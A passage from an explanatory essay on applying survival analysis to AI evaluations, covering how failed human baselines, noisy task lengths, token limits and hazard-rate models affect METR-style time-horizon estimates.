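2. For each failure, calculate the chance of needing longer than the time observed, 1 − Φ((log t − μ)/s), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.
3. Multiply the four numbers together, and find the μ and s that make the product largest.

The task's rating is e^μ, which is both the median and the geometric mean of a log-normal distribution, so it can be compared directly with METR's rating.

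Two successes are too few to estimate the spread reliably, so borrowing a value from other tasks makes sense. In a March 2026 note on its modelling choices, METR estimated s at 0.78 for individual baselines. With that value, the task is 5.2 hours long. The true spread may be larger, because METR measured it among successes only. A spread of 1 would give 5.8 hours.

| How the failures count | Task length |
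|---|---|
| Left out, geometric mean (METR's method) | 2.8 hours |
| As never finishing: time by which half of those who started had finished | 4.0 hours |
| Censored, Kaplan–Meier median | 4.0 hours |
| Censored, log-normal median with s = 0.78 | 5.2 hours |
| Censored, constant-hazard median | 5.9 hours |
| Censored, constant-hazard mean | 8.5 hours |

Censoring would deal well with some of the failures METR worries about. If the two people had got bored and quit after ten minutes, the log-normal fit would still rate the task at 2.8 hours, because almost nobody finishes such a task in ten minutes, so quitting that early is barely evidence of its length. The failure at hour eight raises the rating much more.

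The harder problem is that censoring assumes people who stopped had the same prospects as those still working. Someone who left because she expected the task to take all day probably needed longer, so 5.2 hours would be too short. Someone who left because she lacked the expertise also needed longer, but her time shouldn't affect a rating for qualified people, so 5.2 hours could be too long. METR's screen and audio recordings of its baseliners could help it tell these cases apart.

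### Tasks that nobody finished

When nobody succeeds at a task, METR has no successful times to average, so it relies on an estimate by a researcher or outside expert, informed by similar tasks and informal test runs.

Failed attempts can show when an expert's estimate of a task's length is too low. Suppose four people each work for eight hours without success. The constant-hazard formula gives an infinite average, since it divides 32 hours by zero successes. But if the average were six hours, the chance of all four failing would be e^(−32/6), or 0.5%. At the 95% level, the data are consistent only with averages above 32/3, or about 11 hours. An expert who guessed six hours should raise that guess, unless the four people were unqualified or weren't trying.

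This matters more as METR adds harder tasks. In the original suite, researchers estimated the lengths of 21 of the 169 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the 228-task suite METR introduced in January 2026 typically had about four human attempts per task. For 29% of tasks, METR had no valid baseline time, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's value.

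### How longer tasks would change the horizons

Suppose METR multiplied every task length by the same number, c. The fitted curve predicts the same success rates as before if the horizon is also multiplied by c, because

β(log(ch) − log(ct)) = β(log h − log t).

If c is 1.5, a two-hour horizon becomes three hours and a 12-hour horizon becomes 18. The ratio between any two agents' horizons stays the same, so horizons still take the same time to double.

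In practice the correction would be larger for long tasks. A simple way to represent this is to replace log t with a + γ log t, where γ is greater than 1. The fit then gives

new log h = a + γ log h, and new β = β/γ.

Horizons now grow γ times as fast on a logarithmic scale, so the doubling time is divided by γ. With γ = 1.1, METR's original estimate of 207 days would fall to 188 days.

A γ of 1.1 is a fairly large correction. Task lengths in the suite span a factor of roughly 10,000, so it makes the longest tasks 10,000^0.1, or about 2.5, times longer relative to the shortest. If censoring doubled the longest tasks and left the shortest alone, γ would be about 1.075 and the doubling time 193 days. METR makes the same argument in a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, saying that even errors that grow with task length wouldn't change the doubling time much when lengths vary so widely.

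Trends over shorter periods are less certain, because recent agents cover a much narrower range of horizons. Going from a one-hour to a 12-hour horizon takes 3.6 doublings. If correcting for censoring left the estimated lengths of one-hour tasks unchanged but doubled those of 12-hour tasks, the same progress would amount to 4.6 doublings, and the doubling time would be 22% shorter. Most of METR's longer tasks have no baselines, and METR acknowledges the related risk that a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort its view of how much progress accelerated in 2025.

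A three-hour task that everyone finished would keep its rating, while one with many failures would get a longer rating. The formula with γ also assumes that all tasks with the same old rating change by the same amount, so METR would have to refit the curves with the new lengths. METR favoured the geometric mean partly because it predicted agents' success better than the ordinary mean, and it could test censoring the same way, by checking whether censored lengths predict success better still.

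### What happened when someone included the failures

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports a reanalysis of this kind. Accounting for failed human attempts raised AI time horizons by 28% to 47% but changed doubling times by less than 10% in every variation. The formulas predict this pattern if accounting for censoring lengthens the estimated times for most of the relevant tasks by a broadly similar proportion.

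A 47% increase is small compared with the uncertainty about any one agent's horizon. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Raising 12 hours by 47% gives about 18 hours, well inside that interval. But leaving out failures biases all the horizons in the same direction, so testing more agents wouldn't average out the error.

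The choice of tasks can matter more than the treatment of failures. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

The doubling time could still be biased if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, because those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones. Putting everyone on the same scale would then require a γ above 1, and progress would be faster than METR estimates. Censoring doesn't fix this, because the bias affects the successful times as well as the failures. ErnestScribbler could not test for it without more data from METR.

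### Noise in the ratings pushes the other way

Even when people succeed at a task, their completion times vary widely. METR estimated in March that 80% of individual baselines fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four.

These errors inflate the horizons of the best agents, because the longest ratings are more likely to be too long than too short. Suppose several tasks really take eight hours, but random error gives one of them a rating of 20. An agent that can do eight-hour tasks then gets credit for a 20-hour one. Plenty of 50-hour tasks mistakenly rated at 20 would balance this, but the suite had no tasks over 30 hours.

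METR can't remove the noise, so it estimated its effect by adding more. It created 200 versions of the data at each of several noise levels, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested that correcting for noise would shorten frontier horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% one. For Opus 4.6, the standard curve gave 7 hours 38 minutes instead of 12 hours. Horizons for agents before Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, hardly changed.

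A simpler check was to count every task rated above eight hours as exactly eight hours long. This lowered recent horizons by only 10% to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so a few tasks with greatly overestimated lengths can't explain the results.

For the most capable agents, the corrections for failed attempts and for noise roughly offset each other. Correcting for failures raises a horizon by 28% to 47%, and correcting for noise then lowers it by 30%, which leaves it between 10% shorter and 3% longer. This estimate is rough because the two corrections aren't independent. A rating based on one quick success and three failures is probably both noisy and too short. Older agents would get only the increase, so horizons would appear to grow slightly more slowly than if METR corrected only for failures.

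A better approach would estimate each task's true length from all its attempts at once, treating successes and failures as in the log-normal fit above and giving guessed lengths a wider margin of error. METR says that accounting for failed baselines is one of the reasonable changes it had not yet made, and it hopes to model the noise directly.

The following changes give a sense of scale. The first figure is ErnestScribbler's and the rest are METR's.

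| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Take failed human attempts into account | 28% to 47% longer |
| Use ordinary means of successful times | About 25% longer |
| Correct for noise in task lengths | About 30% shorter for frontier agents |
| Cap task lengths at eight hours | 10% to 15% shorter for recent agents |
| Use other reasonable curve shapes | Up to 35% shorter for recent agents |
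| Exclude tasks that are publicly available | 40% shorter for Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for others |
| Draw a different sample of tasks | Often a factor of two either way |

Who does the tasks may matter more than any of these. METR had outside contractors and the maintainers of one of its own software projects fix the same issues, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The contractors had to learn how the software worked, as most of METR's baseliners do, so METR thinks its ratings probably overstate how long professionals would need for similar work in their own jobs, even though leaving out failures makes the ratings too short for newcomers.

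### Where the curve is flat

Errors in task lengths matter most if agents' success changes steadily with length, but in one range it barely changes. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relationship between log t and difficulty with a flexible curve. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rises roughly in line with log t elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

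One possible reason is that human times are a poor guide to difficulty on short tasks. When METR staff watched 50 recorded baselines, they found that people on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. Including failed attempts wouldn't fix that, but it would help more on tasks of several hours, where failures are common and longer tasks are harder for AI.

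### Comparing AI with people who also fail

Some critics object to the 50% standard. They argue that if only 20% of qualified people finish a task, an agent that succeeds 30% of the time has outperformed them, even though the task is still beyond the agent's 50% horizon. They would instead compare agents with people's success rates at each task length.

METR has calculated a time horizon for its baseliners, using the same method as for agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* puts it at about 1.5 hours. The same paper gives OpenAI's o3 a horizon of 110 minutes, so at face value o3 had already overtaken the baseliners in 2025.

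METR thinks a human time horizon of 1.5 hours is far too low. It expected around eight hours because people were paid for up to eight hours per task, and it blames the gap largely on the incentive to guess or quit. It also warns that the human and AI figures aren't directly comparable.

The critics' measure usually takes the task length at which the human and AI success curves cross. Setting the two curves equal gives

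log t = (β_AI × log h_AI − β_human × log h_human) / (β_AI − β_human).

Suppose an agent has a five-hour horizon and β = 1, while people have a 1.5-hour horizon and β = 0.6, which means their success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. The agent does better on tasks up to about 30 hours long, where both succeed 14% of the time. If properly motivated people had the eight-hour horizon that METR expected, this crossing point would fall to about 2.5 hours. The choice of how to count people's failures changes the crossing point twelvefold in this example, compared with less than 1.5-fold for the 50% horizon in ErnestScribbler's analysis.

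The crossing is also very sensitive to small changes in the two slopes when they are similar, because the formula divides by the difference between them. In the first case, lowering the agent's β from 1 to 0.8 moves the crossing from 30 hours to about 185, and a β of 0.7 moves it to nearly 7,000. At 0.6 or below, the agent stays ahead however long the tasks get. None of these changes affects the agent's five-hour horizon.

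The critics are right that a task's length tells us little about how many people can do it. Reporting the human success rate next to each length would provide that information without extrapolation. But METR's existing baselines are weak evidence of what people can achieve, since the pay scheme encouraged many of the failures. A fair comparison needs new baselines from people who have a good reason to keep working.

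### Tasks that take people a week

By spring 2026, the best agents had become too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. On its results page, last updated in May, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite then in use. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that the suite had few very long tasks and that the human times for these were more often guesses.

METR extended the measure on 20 November and published its latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that agents such as OpenAI's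 GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

For a 40-hour task, how evaluators treat failed attempts matters less than whether anyone attempted the task at all. Four baselines take a month of skilled work even if everyone succeeds. If evaluators rely on estimates instead, and those are no better than METR's earlier ones, one in five will be wrong by more than a factor of four. Failed attempts are then too useful to discard, because someone who works well for 40 hours without finishing has shown that the task can take a qualified person more than a week. An evaluator with only an expert's guess wouldn't know that.

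## Does an agent run that stops early count as a failure?

METR counts a failed run against an AI agent. This is reasonable when the agent has submitted a wrong answer, but harder to defend when the run stopped because the evaluator's budget ran out, since the agent might have succeeded with a larger budget.

### How agent runs end

*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of simulated cyberattacks, shows how evaluators commonly set limits. Agents get 150 steps to attack a website and 500 to work through an internal network, with a two-hour timeout on every task. They can also stop whenever they believe they have finished. Under rules like these, a run can end in four ways:

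- The agent submits a correct answer.
- The agent submits a wrong answer, often believing it is right.
- The agent stops early without solving the task.
- The run reaches a limit on steps, time, money or tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

Pass/fail scoring gives the same zero to a run that ends with a wrong answer, one that stops early, and one that reaches its limit. But a final wrong answer and an early stop are competing events, because the run can no longer succeed. When a run reaches its limit, its time to success is censored, because the evaluator knows only that success would have taken more than the budget. In *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) define their outcome as the number of interactions until a checker confirms success. They censor runs that stop before then and set the number to infinity if success would never come.

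Some runs fail because the test is broken, and these failures, like those caused by a fire alarm in a human trial, are weak evidence about the agent's ability. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which government AI institutes tested two unnamed models, E and F, on hacking challenges. On one benchmark, a keyword search found signs of technical faults, such as missing files and timeouts, in 40% of Model F's failed runs and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one task misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

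For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR researchers read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and labelled each by cause. They attributed 8 GPT-4 failures and 16 o1 failures to premature abandonment, and 12 GPT-4 failures and 2 o1 failures to repeating an unsuccessful action. This doesn't necessarily mean o1 quit more readily, because it solved more tasks and so the ones it failed were harder. The labels also don't show how each run ended. An agent that keeps repeating an action might eventually submit a wrong answer or continue until its budget runs out.

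An agent can also stop early because it wrongly concludes that the task is finished. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tests whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap, reusable tools, with a limit of 5 million tokens. In 39 of its 60 runs, the agent chose to stop. One agent concluded that it had 49 items to process when there were millions, submitted 49 answers and stopped with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. A bigger budget wouldn't have helped that agent, but some of the runs that hit the limit improved substantially when the researchers let them continue.

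Telling an agent to continue after it has stopped may not help. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) reports that an agent restarted in the conversation where it decided to stop mostly makes the same decision again. Starting over from scratch is more promising. For 45 of the 79 tasks in the easier of the two hacking benchmarks, Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. An agent that gives up on one run may therefore still be able to do the task.

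### Two agents and two budgets

Suppose two agents each attempt a task ten times with a limit of 2 million tokens per run. The evaluator then raises the limit to 10 million, which only allows unfinished runs to continue.

| How the run ended | Quick agent, either limit | Persistent agent, 2 million | Persistent agent, 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Wrong answer | 2 | 1 | 2 |
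| Gave up | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Reached the limit | 0 | 6 | 2 |

The quick agent has the higher success rate at the lower token limit, 40% to 30%, and the lower one at the higher limit, 40% to 60%. Both results are correct for their budgets. An evaluator who had only the first result could still tell from how the runs ended that the ranking might change with a larger budget. All ten of the quick agent's runs had finished, so more tokens couldn't raise its 40%. Six of the persistent agent's runs were still going, so its success rate with an unlimited budget could have been anything from 30% to 90%.

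Evaluators can save money by giving the higher limit to only some runs. Suppose the persistent agent makes 20 attempts, ten with each limit, and the results are those in the table. Nine succeed, but the overall rate of 45% doesn't describe either budget. Instead, the evaluator can use all 20 runs to estimate what happens up to 2 million tokens: 30% succeed and 60% are still going. Only six of the unfinished runs are allowed to continue, and three of those succeed. The estimated share that succeed within 10 million tokens is

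0.30 + 0.60 × 3/6 = 0.60.

This calculation combines results the way Kaplan and Meier combined their two batches of items, except that it keeps wrong answers in the denominator. It works because the evaluator set the limits without looking at how the runs were going.

Maor Lotan and colleagues apply this idea to agents in everyday use. When a user stops a run before it succeeds, their system can continue it in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment. The system chooses at random which runs to continue, and the probabilities it sets determine how much weight each continued run gets. A run that had a one-in-four chance of being continued counts four times. The method resembles paying randomly chosen quitters to carry on, but without the risk that many of them refuse.

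### How much a larger budget helps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular tested AI agents on hacking tasks with larger token budgets. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI, reports that agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Under the lower limit, those tasks would have looked beyond the agents' abilities.

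In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks, and the benefit varied a lot by subject. They counted a run as successful from the token at which it first reached a correct answer, and kept every run in the denominator. For tasks that an agent either solves or doesn't, the resulting curve is the cumulative incidence of success, with tokens in place of hours.

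| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Higher limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
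| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gain on TerminalBench was small partly because the token limit rose only a little. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens, so their scores there are lower bounds. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual budget.

If an agent's completion rate has stopped rising with more steps, that is a good reason to treat its remaining runs as failures. In *DeskCraft* (2026), a benchmark of professional computer work, the model Kimi K2.6 completed 17.0% of tasks within 25 steps, 34.3% within 100 and 35.7% within 181. It was allowed up to 300 steps but completed no tasks after step 200.

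Reaching the token limit doesn't show that a run was close to success. On the harder hacking benchmark, Model E hit its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed runs, yet doubling the limit barely changed its success rate. Seah and colleagues found that it often got stuck repeating almost the same reasoning. In one run it repeatedly wrote that it was giving up but stayed in a loop. If that run later reached the limit, a log of endings would record it as cut off rather than as giving up. Model F hit the limit in only 19% of its failures and gave up in about 40%.

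Asking the agent whether it will finish may not settle the question either. *BAGEN* (2026) had models predict during a puzzle game whether they could still finish within budget. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

Evaluators also decide whether a wrong answer ends the run. McFadyen and colleagues let agents keep submitting, which raised average success by 6 to 17 points over the first answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when agents learned whether each answer was right and 9 when they didn't. For both figures, an agent succeeded if any of its answers was correct. Outside a test, someone would still have to pick out the correct answer. On most of the benchmarks, success rates were lower when the researchers counted only the first or last submission.

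### Budgets and time horizons

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit is more likely to cut them off. For example, AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours for *The Last Ones*, a simulated attack on a company network. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

This can change a time horizon substantially. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. That sevenfold change is far larger than the 28% to 47% that ErnestScribbler found from including people's failed attempts, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

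Newer models made better use of the extra tokens, so measured progress was also faster at the higher limit. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper, which makes the doubling time about 38% shorter (1/1.6 ≈ 0.62). AISI notes that METR's results suggest more tokens don't keep helping on all software tasks, so the effect may be smaller outside hacking.

### Setting and reporting the limit

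Unlimited runs would be expensive, so evaluators have to set a limit. AISI and Irregular suggest calculating the cost per success at several limits, the equivalent of hours worked per success in a human trial. They expect this cost to fall at first, as higher limits let more runs succeed, and then to rise as the extra tokens go to runs that are making no progress.

In the invented example, suppose the persistent agent's correct answers came after 0.5, 1, 1.5, 3, 5 and 8 million tokens, and its wrong answers after 1 and 6 million. With the lower limit, its runs use 16 million tokens for three successes, or 5.3 million each. With the higher limit, they use 46 million for six, or 7.7 million each. Although the lower limit uses fewer tokens per success, an evaluator who wants to know whether the agent is dangerous should still use the higher one, because a determined attacker may be willing to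 pay for the extra tokens. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost only about $10 each on average.

Limits are hard to compare across studies because some evaluators set them in tokens and others in steps or hours. McFadyen and colleagues had to estimate how many tokens agents would have used when a time or step limit stopped them. *Stateless Language Agents* counts tokens instead of hours because elapsed time also depends on how fast the model and the scoring system run, and on how many agents work at once.

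AISI wants evaluators to report every limit on a run, including caps on tokens, steps, time and cost, and says that some now do, but inconsistently. It would also help to publish how many runs ended in each way. A reader learns much more from "30% succeeded and 60% reached the limit" than from "30% succeeded".

### Surviving until the first fatal mistake

Some researchers apply survival analysis to agents differently. They count an agent as "surviving" a task if it reaches the end without a fatal mistake, so the event is failure instead of success. They measure time by how long a person would need for the task, which METR (2026) notes is usually much longer than the agent takes.

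Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest model of this kind. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, so its success rate on tasks of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h),

where h is its 50% time horizon. Like a radioactive element, the agent has a half-life. If it has a two-hour horizon, it succeeds at 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. Ord suggested that long tasks might consist of many steps, with failure at any one of them ruining the whole.

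The model predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, METR's estimates were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Human results fitted less well. People succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard would leave them succeeding at only 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%. (Ord gives the prediction as 6.25%, apparently by halving the success rate each time the length doubles instead of squaring it. The correct figure strengthens his point.)

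Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data in January. It can be written as

S(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^κ).

If κ is 1, this is Ord's model. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and an agent that gets through the early part becomes less likely to fail. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. With a two-hour horizon, the curves give these success rates:

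| Task length | κ = 1 | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

These results changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 he concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. The difference matters most to anyone who needs high reliability. An agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of up to 1.7 minutes if κ is 1, but only on tasks of up to about six seconds if κ is 0.6.

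However, METR's logistic curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull. Each fit better for seven of the models Hamilton compared. According to Ord, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's, so he considers horizons at that reliability deeply uncertain.

### A falling average with constant hazards

There is a more basic problem with concluding that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard of 1 per hour on half of all tasks and 0.1 per hour on the other half. The average hazard starts at 0.55 per hour.

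After two hours, the agent has survived e^(−2), or 14%, of the risky tasks and e^(−0.2), or 82%, of the safe ones. Most of the surviving runs are now on safe tasks, so the average hazard among them is

(0.14 × 1 + 0.82 × 0.1) / (0.14 + 0.82) = 0.23.

The average has fallen by more than half, although neither hazard changed. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Hazard ratios in human trials have a similar selection problem.

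Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that even a perfectly measured horizon curve may not show whether the hazard within tasks is falling, constant or rising. If the hazard within each task follows a Weibull pattern with shape k, and tasks can differ in difficulty by any amount, then a Weibull horizon curve with κ = 0.6 is compatible with every k of 0.6 or above. When Zhao simulated tasks of varied difficulty with constant hazards, a Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53.

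### What repeated runs can add

Zhao's solution is to look at how often two runs of the same task both succeed. In the example with two kinds of task, this happens on two-hour tasks with probability

(0.14² + 0.82²) / 2 = 0.34.

A single run succeeds on four-hour tasks with the same probability, (e^(−4) + e^(−0.4)) / 2 = 0.34. This is because, when hazards are constant, two two-hour runs carry the same total risk as one four-hour run, however the difficulty of tasks varies.

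If the hazard rises within a task, the second half of a four-hour task is riskier than the first, so one four-hour run is riskier than two two-hour runs. A single task as risky as the pair must then be shorter than four hours. If the hazard falls, it must be longer. In Zhao's model, this task is 2^(1/k) times as long as each task in the pair, so comparing the two success rates gives an estimate of k.

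Zhao analysed two releases of repeated-run data that METR had already published. One has 170 tasks and about 41,600 runs, and the other has 228 tasks and about 24,000 runs. The releases share 155 tasks, so they aren't independent tests.

No model in either release showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the older release, the five most capable models all showed evidence of a rising hazard. For GPT-5, the matching task was about 1.23 times as long as the original (95% interval 1.09 to 1.45), whereas a constant hazard implies a factor of two.

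The newer release gives weaker support. Runs launched together might fail together, for instance because of a shared server problem, which would make the hazard appear to rise. Zhao therefore compared runs from different batches. This was possible for five of the ten most capable models, and three of those five showed a rising hazard. When Zhao instead used all pairs of runs but only tasks whose lengths came from timed human attempts, none of the ten showed one.

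The method also assumes that difficulty varies by the same amount among short and long tasks, and that METR's logistic curve is the right shape. The hardest assumption to justify is that an eight-hour task is like a two-hour task, only longer. If long tasks are different in kind, and their difficulty for agents grows faster than the time humans need to complete them, the results would look the same even if agents never became more error-prone as they worked. Zhao suggests testing agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths to separate these explanations.

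Token limits could bias the results in the same direction. If the limit is too low for long tasks, every run on those tasks fails, and an analyst who counts those runs as mistakes will see a hazard that rises steeply with task length. Anyone fitting these models should therefore first check how many failed runs reached the limit.

These analyses use only whether each run succeeded, not when it went wrong. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* records the timing for 84,540 runs in which an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or hold out for a larger one. The researchers drew Kaplan–Meier curves, modelled the hazard at each step and calculated that agents held out for an average of 16.5 steps, the restricted mean survival time (RMST). *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) uses similar methods. Both studies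 measure how long agents resist a temptation, not how long they take to complete a task, but evaluators could apply the same methods to ordinary benchmarks if they logged when and how each run ended.
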